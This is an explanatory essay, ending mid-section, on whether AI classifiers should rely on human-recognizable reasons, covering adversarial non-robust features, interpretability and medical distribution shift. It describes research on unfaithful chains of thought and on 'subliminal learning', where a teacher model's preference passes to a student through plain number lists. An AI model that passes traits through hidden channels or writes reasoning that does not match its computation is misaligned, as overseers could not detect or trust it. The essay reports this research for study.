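# Should AI systems be required to rely on human-recognizable reasons?

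## What counts as a human-recognizable reason?

Machine learning builds software from examples. To build a program that detects tumours, developers collect images that specialists have labelled, rather than writing rules for telling a tumour from healthy tissue. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. The finished program is called a model, and a model that sorts its inputs into classes is called a classifier. A classifier can be accurate while relying on reasons that no specialist has ever used. People disagree about whether to allow this, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what makes a reason human-recognizable.

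*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from tissue slides. Mouton and colleagues first trained a network normally on a public set of small pathology images in nine classes. They then added an adversarial perturbation to each training image, a tiny change chosen to push the network towards a randomly picked wrong answer, and relabelled the image with that answer. No pixel value changed by more than 4 parts in 255. To a person, the new collection should look like the old one with its labels scrambled. Yet a fresh network trained only on this collection averaged 59% accuracy across the classes on unaltered test images held back from training, compared with 11% for guessing. Only the faint patterns added by the perturbations agreed with the new labels, so the second network must have learned from them. Mouton and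 colleagues inferred from the size of the change that a specialist would notice nothing, but they did not show the images to pathologists.

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses. More exactly, the paper defines it as a function that turns an image into a number that correlates with the correct label. For an image *x* with label *y*, the loss *L* measures how wrong the network *f*'s answer is. The adversarial perturbation is the change *δ* to the image that makes *L*(*y*, *f*(*x* + *δ*)) as large as possible while no entry of *δ* exceeds a small bound *ε*. A feature is robust if it still points to the correct class at *x* + *δ*, and non-robust if it points to another class.

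A hospital that installed such a classifier would also have to worry about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For tissue slides, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) lists scanners, staining and patient populations as sources of this shift. Test data usually come from the same pool as the training data, so a high test score doesn't show that the classifier will still work when the data shift.

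A recognizable reason is a consideration that causally drives a system's output and that an informed person can identify and see as relevant to the question. The planted patterns drive the second network's answers, but a person cannot pick them out or see why they should indicate muscle or mucus. They are alien reasons, which drive the output but which informed people cannot perceive, name or follow.

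### Reasons, justifications and good reasons

The causal half of that definition matters as much as the human half. A consideration that anyone can follow is not the system's reason if it played no part in the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, puts the first model's internal state into words. The second model's explanations will therefore resemble a player's whether or not they match what drove the move. Lipton points out that people also misstate their reasons, as when admissions officers credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" that were really based on race or gender. The technical term for how closely a stated reason matches what produced the output is faithfulness.

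Many language models write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It looks like a record of the model's reasoning but may not be one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as one adds on a clock face by turning the hand through one angle and then another. If they are right, a model that wrote that it had added the units and carried the one would be describing a correct method it had not used, and a reader who had only the text could not tell.

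A recognizable reason can also be a bad one. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. Any doctor recognizes that asthma is relevant to pneumonia, but can also see that a triage desk must not use it this way, since sending asthmatic patients to the back of the queue would remove the treatment that had kept them alive.

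The coiled numbers are the reverse case, since few people would have recognized them as a way of adding before researchers worked them out, yet the method is sound because turning through one angle and then another adds the two. Medicine seldom offers that kind of proof. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays*, Shamai, Binenbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict from ordinary stained slides whether a breast tumour carries the estrogen receptor, which laboratories normally establish with a separate antibody stain. In the larger of two patient groups, its predictions matched the antibody stain 92% of the time, but only among the half of patients for whom its score was decisive. The paper describes the tissue patterns behind such predictions as previously unobserved. If those patterns reflect the tumour's biology, they are good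 reasons that nobody had recognized, but the evidence that they do is statistical.

### Four ways a reason can be alien

The tissue patterns in the opening case are imperceptible because they consist of differences in shade too slight for the eye to detect. More experience with slides would presumably not help anyone see them.

Other features are visible, but people have never picked them out or named them. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known to be possible. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested 26 ophthalmologists on the task and found that they performed at chance, no better than 31 people without the expertise. The researchers then taught the ophthalmologists to look for features identified through their work with a network, and scores rose sharply.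 Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe some of the differences in words. Women's optic discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the centre of sharp vision, and the retina around the disc is greener. A simple statistical model using 42 such measurements identifies sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over forty. A network described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* reached 85.4% in healthy eyes. The two figures come from different patients and are only roughly comparable, but Yamashita and colleagues suspect that their measurements miss some of the differences.

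A reason can also be too long to follow, even if every step is plain. Lipton's strictest test of understanding is whether a person could use the input and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) passes this test, but a tree with many thousands of branches fails, as does an unwieldy list of rules, even if each rule is in ordinary English. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network may be easier to understand than either.

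Finally, a reason may rest on concepts that people lack. The usual example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move rested on a general idea about the board that no human player had formed and that people still have not worked out. Chess offers better evidence, because researchers have extracted such ideas from a chess program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, drew concepts out of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and used puzzles to teach them to four top grandmasters, all of whom improved. In a later version of the work, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary, and four players is a very small sample.

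Some evidence that looks similar is weaker. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched the layers of a chess-playing network for human ideas such as control of the centre. Simple detectors found these ideas with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deep ones. The researchers interpret this fall as a drift towards alien representations, but it shows only that the human ideas became harder to detect. The deep layers might hold new concepts, or they might have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move.

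The borders between these cases are not sharp. Hewitt and colleagues grant an opponent's point that a long enough description in existing words may convey any machine concept, but they answer that people who had no word for a house and had to describe one each time could hardly talk about houseboats or courthouses. On that view, describing a missing concept in old words produces a reason too long to follow. Training can also make a reason more recognizable. The retinal features were alien to the 26 ophthalmologists before their training and at least partly recognizable after it, so a rule that admits only recognizable reasons has to specify who must recognize them and after how much teaching.

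### The trouble with "interpretable"

Lawmakers, researchers and vendors seldom speak of recognizable reasons. They ask for interpretable models, but Lipton complains that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. He sorts its uses into two groups.

Transparency concerns how a model works. It can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning (one branch of a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150"), or that the training procedure has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution. A model can be transparent in one of these senses but not another. Even intuitive parts can mislead. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign when old age is added as an input.

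After-the-fact explanation, which Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability, gives people more information from a model after it has produced an answer. Examples include verbal explanations, similar past cases, and heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output. Because this approach does not require the model to be simple, it does not reduce accuracy, but its explanations are also not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer.

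The confusion extends to individual features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent, and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition. They separate several properties. A feature is readable if users can tell what it refers to, understandable if it concerns something real that they can reason about, and meaningful if they have cause to think it relates to the thing predicted. In their work on a model that scores reports of possible child abuse, one input was whether the parents' dates of birth were missing from the file. Screeners could read and understand this feature. But two missing dates greatly lowered the model's estimate of risk, and one expert could not imagine why that would protect a child, so by the definition above it is not a recognizable reason.

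### What a requirement could govern

A reason constraint is any rule or training method that limits a system to recognizable reasons. Different constraints act on different parts of the system, and some proposals regulate only what happens to the answer, not the reasons behind it.

| What the rule governs | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The features used | A lender's model may use only facts on an approved list | Familiar facts in a combination too long to follow |
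| The model's form | A hospital accepts only short rule lists or weighted scores | Inputs that are themselves obscure, such as an unexplained quantity "x12" |
| The written reasoning | A language model must set out its working in plain language | Working that reads well and did not produce the answer |
| The checking of the output | A laboratory confirms the prediction with a chemical test | Any reason at all, provided the answer passes |

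Someone can support one of these rules without supporting the others. The child-abuse model was linear and people had chosen its inputs by hand, so it satisfied a strict reading of the first two rules, but it had more than 400 inputs and its users were still confused. A rule about checking does not constrain reasons, so someone who thinks a confirmed answer is enough can support it and oppose the rest.

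The table's examples of all four rules concern reasons for believing something, such as that a tissue is muscle or that an applicant will repay. Motives for acting raise different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, add that reflection about what to do itself moves people to act. A strange reason for a true belief about a tissue slide can be harmless, but a strange aim may not be in a system that books, buys or gives orders.

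The case for requiring recognizable reasons starts from the limits of testing. Testing the pneumonia model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because asthmatic patients in those records survived too. People caught the error because they could see the word "asthma" and knew how hospitals treat the condition. They couldn't check an alien reason this way. They would learn that it had stopped working only after it caused harm, and anyone the decision injured would have nothing definite to dispute.

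Against this, Lipton observes that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any model able to match or surpass people on complex tasks. If the patterns in breast tissue do reveal the estrogen receptor, a correct result helps the patient even if nobody can describe the patterns, and a rule against using them also harms patients, though less visibly. Opponents of a requirement add that society already trusts doctors and judges whose brains nobody can inspect. Lipton agrees that people are not transparent in any of the technical senses. But in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he rejects the conclusion that people's explanations are worthless, because almost everyone who draws it still asks other people to explain their actions.

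## Are patterns that people cannot see really predictive?

Adversarial perturbations are tiny changes to an image that flip a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them alter patterns that indicate what the image contains, although people cannot see those patterns. Most researchers had previously thought the changes were meaningless in themselves and showed a fault in the network, usually overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new ones. If the 2019 proposal is right, such patterns are alien reasons that are predictive, at least on data like the training data.

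Their definitions cover the simplest case, in which each input *x* belongs to one of two classes and its label *y* is +1 or −1. Pairs (*x*, *y*) come from a distribution *D*, the source of both training and test data. A feature *f* is again a function that gives a number for each input, here rescaled so that over the data it averages zero and has a variance of one. The feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

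E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

where E means the average over pairs from *D*. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature usually points the right way. The feature is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*

Here *δ* is a change to the input, and "inf" is the lowest value that any change in a permitted set Δ can produce. The second average therefore measures how well the feature predicts when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful non-robust feature is *ρ*-useful for some *ρ* clearly above zero but not *γ*-robustly useful even for *γ* = 0, so under attack it points to the wrong label on average.

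Human perception enters these definitions only through Δ, which Ilyas and colleagues define as a set of changes too small for people to notice. Their classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers, so it does not favor a visible feature such as "has a tail" over an invisible one that predicts equally well.

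### How faint signals add up

A pattern can be highly predictive and yet too faint for people to notice. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model to show how. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and there are 900 weak features, each following its own bell curve with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 54% of the time.

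The average of all 900 also has a mean of 0.1 in the label's direction, but its variance is only 1/900, so its standard deviation is about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. Each shift is only a fifth of that feature's normal spread, but because all 900 shifts are in the same direction, the mean of the features' average moves from 0.1 to −0.1. That is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 90% accurate with or without the attack.

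Combining the features in a cleverer way would not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with an error rate of *e* on ordinary data can be right at most *e* · *p*/(1 − *p*) of the time under this attack. With *p* = 0.9, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 9% of the time under attack. To keep its overall error rate to 1%, it must correctly classify at least nine-tenths of the cases where the strong feature misleads, which is possible only if the weak features outweigh the strong one. When the strong feature is right, the attack makes the case statistically identical to a misleading case from the other class, so the classifier again relies on the weak features and gets the case wrong.

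This conflict depends on the example's setup, in which no robust feature is more than 90% reliable. Ilyas and colleagues give a different example, in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives further toy cases in which the trade-off disappears. Some evidence suggests that real data resemble the Tsipras model. On images of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while one trained to resist attack gave no weight to features whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

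### Rebuilding the training images

Ilyas and colleagues looked for invisible features in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They began with adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image in the way most likely to cause an error, then trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. A network trained this way cannot rely much on non-robust features.

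They then used this robust network to rebuild the whole training set. For a picture of a ship, for example, they recorded the numbers in the network's last layer before its output, which are the features it relies on. They took a random training picture, such as a frog, and adjusted its pixels until the network computed nearly the same numbers for it as for the ship. They added the altered picture to the new set with the label "ship". Features that the robust network did not use kept roughly their values from the random picture, so across the new set those features were no longer linked to the labels. Finally, they trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

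| How the network was trained | Ordinary test images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network's features, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network's features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training method alone does not explain the network's vulnerability. The control images tend to look like the random pictures they were made from, so a person would often see a frog labelled "ship". The network trained on them still classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly.

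The rebuilt images give less protection than 48.2% suggests, because the attack in that test was mild. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. The filter's failure to remove all of these features is not evidence against their existence.

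### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment tests whether invisible features are enough by themselves. It follows the same steps as the tissue-slide experiment. Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network to perturb each training image towards a target class, relabelled the image to match, and trained a new network on the result. They limited the total change to each image so that, if spread evenly, it would shift each pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

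In one version, they picked the target at random, and the new network scored 63.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%. In the other, they shifted every label by one place, so that all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dogs". The network trained on these labels scored 43.7%. On a set of larger images with nine classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

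The result for the shifted labels is more surprising. With random labels, a network that used only visible content should end up guessing. With shifted labels, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. In a training image labelled "deer", only the faint pattern added by the perturbation could help anyone recognize a real deer. When the new network was shown a real deer, the visible shape pointed to "dog" and the faint pattern to "deer", and the network followed the faint pattern more often. Its answers matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2%.

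If adversarial perturbations exploited only quirks of one network, a second network trained on the perturbed images would have learned nothing about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also checked their procedure by using a robust network to compute the perturbations. The new network then scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to match the visible content of the photographs to the shifted labels, as expected if those perturbations added no useful invisible pattern.

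Their account also explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained separately. If both networks learned the same faint features from similar data, altering those features should mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

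### Some perturbations are only bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a comment on this work in the online journal *Distill*, identified a flaw in the random-label version. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class as well as an invisible one, and when labels are random, a classifier can learn from even that slight link. Using only ten provably robust features, Goh trained a simple classifier on the random-label set and got 23.5% accuracy on real test images. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from faint traces of ordinary visible features, and the same may be true of the tissue-slide result. On the shifted set, the same method gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that invisible features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019),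 also in *Distill*, that this concern was one of their main reasons for making the shifted set.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations with no useful content by training ten extra networks on the same task and searching for changes that fooled the target network but not the other ten. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard perturbations fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new perturbations. The resulting network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only to match the visible content of the images to the wrong labels.

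Even with standard perturbations, Nakkiran's version of the experiment gave a less clear result than the original. With one way of limiting the changes, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. With another, it scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. Invisible features were useful in both cases, but whether they had more influence than visible ones depended on the details of the attack.

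Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. Any robust feature can be made non-robust by adding a term that is zero on every real image but changes greatly under a tiny perturbation. The new feature predicts exactly as well as the old one, so every data set with a useful feature has a useful non-robust one, whatever its images are like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a similar construction. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their theory allows such hybrids but pointed out that the shifted-label experiment rules them out as an explanation. A perturbation would flip only the useless term, leaving the useful part attached to the false label, and a network trained on such images would fail on real photographs. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, namely that the patterns changed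 by the perturbation are themselves predictive.

Engstrom and colleagues replied to the main charge that they had never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so networks would remain open to attack even if every bug were fixed. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not fool other networks and that other networks learned nothing from them, as their theory predicts for perturbations without features.

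Researchers can now estimate how much an attack relies on features that networks share and how much on blind spots in a single network. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, then measure how much the copies' average output changes between the original image and the perturbed one. They divide this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as replacing a cat with a deer would. A score near 0 means that the copies' output barely changes, so the attack exploits a blind spot in the original network. Many of the weakest successful attacks on ordinary networks scored near 0, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features.

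A separate check supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images, using the same mild alterations as in the network's training. The network still gave standard adversarial examples the false label 95% of the time, but it labelled about 86% of Nakkiran's kind correctly again. Crawford and colleagues expect some examples to fall between the two kinds. Their score also assumes that retrained copies of a network rely on the same features, which may not be true for some designs and data sets.

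### Useful to which learner?

Networks with the same design, trained the same way on the same images, could still share habits that have little to do with the images. Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should help under very different kinds of training. They rebuilt images to contain only robust or only non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them by three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal descriptions and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original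 images.

On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, including ordinary labelled training, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and don't capture the essence of the images.

This narrows the original claim but does not overturn it. The test used features from networks trained with labels, and it shows that those features work poorly for other kinds of training. It does not show whether those methods have useful invisible features of their own. Training without labels also does little to preserve a faint signal that is useful only for predicting the label. For someone who wants a classifier, the 43.7% result on real photographs still holds. But if a "real feature" is one that any competent learner would find in the images,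 most of these patterns are not real features.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned where the information comes from. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set, so this kind of learning does not require perturbations. Wallace explained both results as distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. The wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about how that network classifies images.

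In another test, Wallace used a network that reads handwritten digits to label each picture in a set of clothing pictures with a digit, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels, then read real digits with 91% accuracy. A dress has nothing to do with the shape of an 8, so everything the second network learned about digits came from the first network through its labels.

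Engstrom and colleagues replied that distilling features was the same as their own hypothesis. The first network had learned its features from correctly labelled photographs, and a second network could not have done well on new photographs if those features had been useless. They added that Nakkiran's perturbed images were also consistent with the first network's answers, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing true. This is a good answer for the photographs, but the clothing pictures show that training data can contain a great deal of information about the model that labelled it and none about the things depicted.

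### Number strings that pass on a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case of this in language models, which they named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl, and it also mentions owls in its answers to everyday questions.

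The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all of the student's internal numbers, the student named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained by low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on, named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest add-on.

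Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, regard the effect as a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In their tests, it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights and usually faded when the surrounding text changed. One student model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when given the standard opening instruction from its training, but in 13% without any opening instruction, not far above the 9% of an untrained model.

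Later experiments contradict the claim that low-rank adaptation is necessary. Feng and colleagues found that other standard ways of limiting how much a model changes also strengthen the effect, and that full training can produce it with far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model using full training and the simplest training algorithm. These results do not contradict the separate finding by Nief and colleagues of sensitivity to context.

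Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting point that the teacher and student share. If the teacher differs from the student by a small change Δ*θ* in its internal numbers *θ*, their outputs on the number task differ by approximately *J*Δ*θ*, where the matrix *J* contains how strongly each output responds to each entry of *θ*. A student trained to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ*θ*. The dot product of that direction with Δ*θ* is the squared length of *J*Δ*θ*, which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's whole internal state, including any part that concerns owls. If the two models have different starting points, the gap between them is no longer a small change, and the argument gives no reason to expect the trait to carry over.

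The experiments broadly fit this account, though a shared start helps greatly without being strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of teacher and student pairs and looked at the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. In those runs, the probability of the target animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same small model. The median was 6.0 points when they had the same starting numbers but a different order of training data, and 0.8 when both the starting numbers and the order differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds evidence from steering vectors in two related 7-billion-parameter models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal numbers that produces a trait when added. A vector taken from either model made the other's number lists easier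 to predict, although less reliably than that model's ordinary text. The benefit was not consistent across model families.

Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These scrambled lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A person with a spreadsheet could find that some numbers came up too often, but could not tell that this reflected a preference for owls, because nobody can see how the two are connected.

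Traits can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues report that in these cases people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in the text. The meaning of these traces does not depend on one model's internal arrangement, which would explain why they can affect unrelated models. The number lists work mainly when the model trained on them is built almost exactly like the model that wrote them.

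Calling a pattern predictive therefore requires specifying what it predicts and which learners can use it. The number lists are evidence about the teacher that wrote them, and mainly its near copies can use them. The invisible patterns in photographs pass a harder test, because they predicted labels that people had assigned and networks of several designs could use them. When a working system uses a pattern that people cannot recognize, agreement between two models descended from the same base is weak confirmation, because the models may share a code unrelated to the subject. Agreement among models with different starting points and different kinds of training is stronger evidence, provided that the answers used to score them don't come from a related model.

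## Do such patterns keep working when conditions change?

A pattern can predict well in one hospital and fail in another. Supporters of recognizable features expect those features to fail less often, because people tend to pick out features that reflect lasting facts. For example, pneumonia clouds the lungs in every hospital. A faint pattern of pixels may also come from the disease, but if it comes from the scanner, it will disappear with a new scanner.

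Researchers usually put this argument in terms of causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out a mathematical version. Suppose a model *g* has learned exactly how an outcome *Y* depends on its direct causes. Suppose also that new conditions may change the features *X* in any way but leave that dependence alone. Then

E[*ℓ*(*Y*, *g*(*X*))] ≤ min over *f* of max over *Q* of E_*Q*[*ℓ*(*Y*, *f*(*X*))]

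The left side is the average loss of *g* under the new conditions. The right side is the smallest worst-case average loss that any model *f* can achieve across the conditions *Q* that could arise. So no other model has a lower worst-case loss than *g*, though another model may do much better under mild changes. A rule requiring recognizable features provides this worst-case protection only if people can tell which features are causes.

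### Five medical tasks

Mouton and colleagues used five public collections of medical images to test how well invisible patterns keep working under new conditions. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the collections. PathMNIST, the source of the tissue slides in the relabelling experiment, shows colon tissue. PneumoniaMNIST has chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and OctMNIST has retinal scans in four diagnostic groups. OrganSMNIST has CT scans of eleven organs, and BreastMNIST has ultrasound images with and without a malignant tumour.

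For each task, Mouton and colleagues trained three networks of the same design. One received ordinary training and could use all features. Another learned only from perturbed and relabelled images, so that it relied mainly on non-robust features. The third, the robust model, received a form of adversarial training that minimizes

error(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + *β* · KL(*f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x* + *δ*))

The first term penalizes wrong answers on ordinary images. The second measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the most damaging permitted perturbation *δ* is applied to the image. Mouton and colleagues set *β* to 5, which heavily penalized networks that relied on easily flipped patterns.

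A toy experiment supports the assumption that adversarial training specifically removes non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 100 features to reproduce, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and features in real images may not separate as clearly.

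Mouton and colleagues then tested all the networks on the original test images and on copies corrupted in ways such as altered contrast, added noise, blurring and JPEG compression. They also attacked the networks with changes chosen to cause errors. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Task and model | Original test images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
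|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, all features | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST, robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, all features | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST, robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

The networks that used all features did best on the original images in all five tasks, and discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. On corrupted images, the robust networks did best in four of the five tasks, and on most data sets the presence of non-robust features lowered accuracy by 8 to 33 points. On corrupted OctMNIST images, the accuracy of the network that used all features fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Most of the networks trained only on non-robust features also fell to just above guessing, which suggests that the loss came from those features.

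PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The robust network was not the best on its corrupted images. The network trained only on non-robust features, which had scored 81.62% on the original images, still did well on the corrupted ones. Some invisible patterns may survive blurring and noise, or this network may also have learned from traces of visible features, the flaw that Goh found in such experiments.

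Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions, on 32-by-32-pixel images with one network design. They also did not train any network on corrupted images, though doing so might have narrowed the gap. Their choice of corruptions probably favoured the robust networks, since blurring, noise and compression all damage fine detail, where faint patterns are most likely to be.

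The PathMNIST result also includes a natural change of conditions. Yang and colleagues report that the original test images come from a different clinical centre than the training images, although Mouton and colleagues treat both as coming from the same source. The ordinary network therefore beat the robust one by 12 points on slides from a new centre. The network trained on non-robust features scored its 59% on the same slides, so at least some of what it had learned carried over to the new centre.

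### How much change makes the robust model better?

A hospital that must choose between the two PathMNIST models needs to know how many of its images will resemble the corrupted ones. If that share is *p*, the ordinary model's expected accuracy is 88.55(1 − *p*) + 24.89*p*, and the robust model's is 76.08(1 − *p*) + 45.78*p*. The robust model loses 12.47 points on each unshifted case and gains 20.89 on each shifted one. The two are equal when

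*p* = 12.47 / (12.47 + 20.89) ≈ 0.37

The robust model therefore does better when more than about 37% of cases are shifted. On OctMNIST, it loses 10.30 points on unshifted cases and gains 33.18 on shifted ones, so it breaks even when about 24% of cases are shifted.

This calculation assumes that real shifted images are as hard as the average corrupted one, that the share of shifted images is the same in every class, and that all errors matter equally. If the robust model's advantage on shifted images were half as large, the break-even shares would rise to 54% and 38%. The calculation also assumes that the hospital cannot tell which images are shifted. If it could detect a blurred slide, it could send that slide to the robust model and use the ordinary model for the rest.

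Even at the break-even point, both PathMNIST models would be right only about 65% of the time and both OctMNIST models about 70%, so a hospital might reasonably reject all four.

The share of shifted cases can also change suddenly, for example when a hospital installs a new scanner, which affects every image it takes. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) found that performance can differ even within one institution. The study tested a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.76 on images from roughly the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022.

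### Invisible patterns that mislead on ordinary photographs

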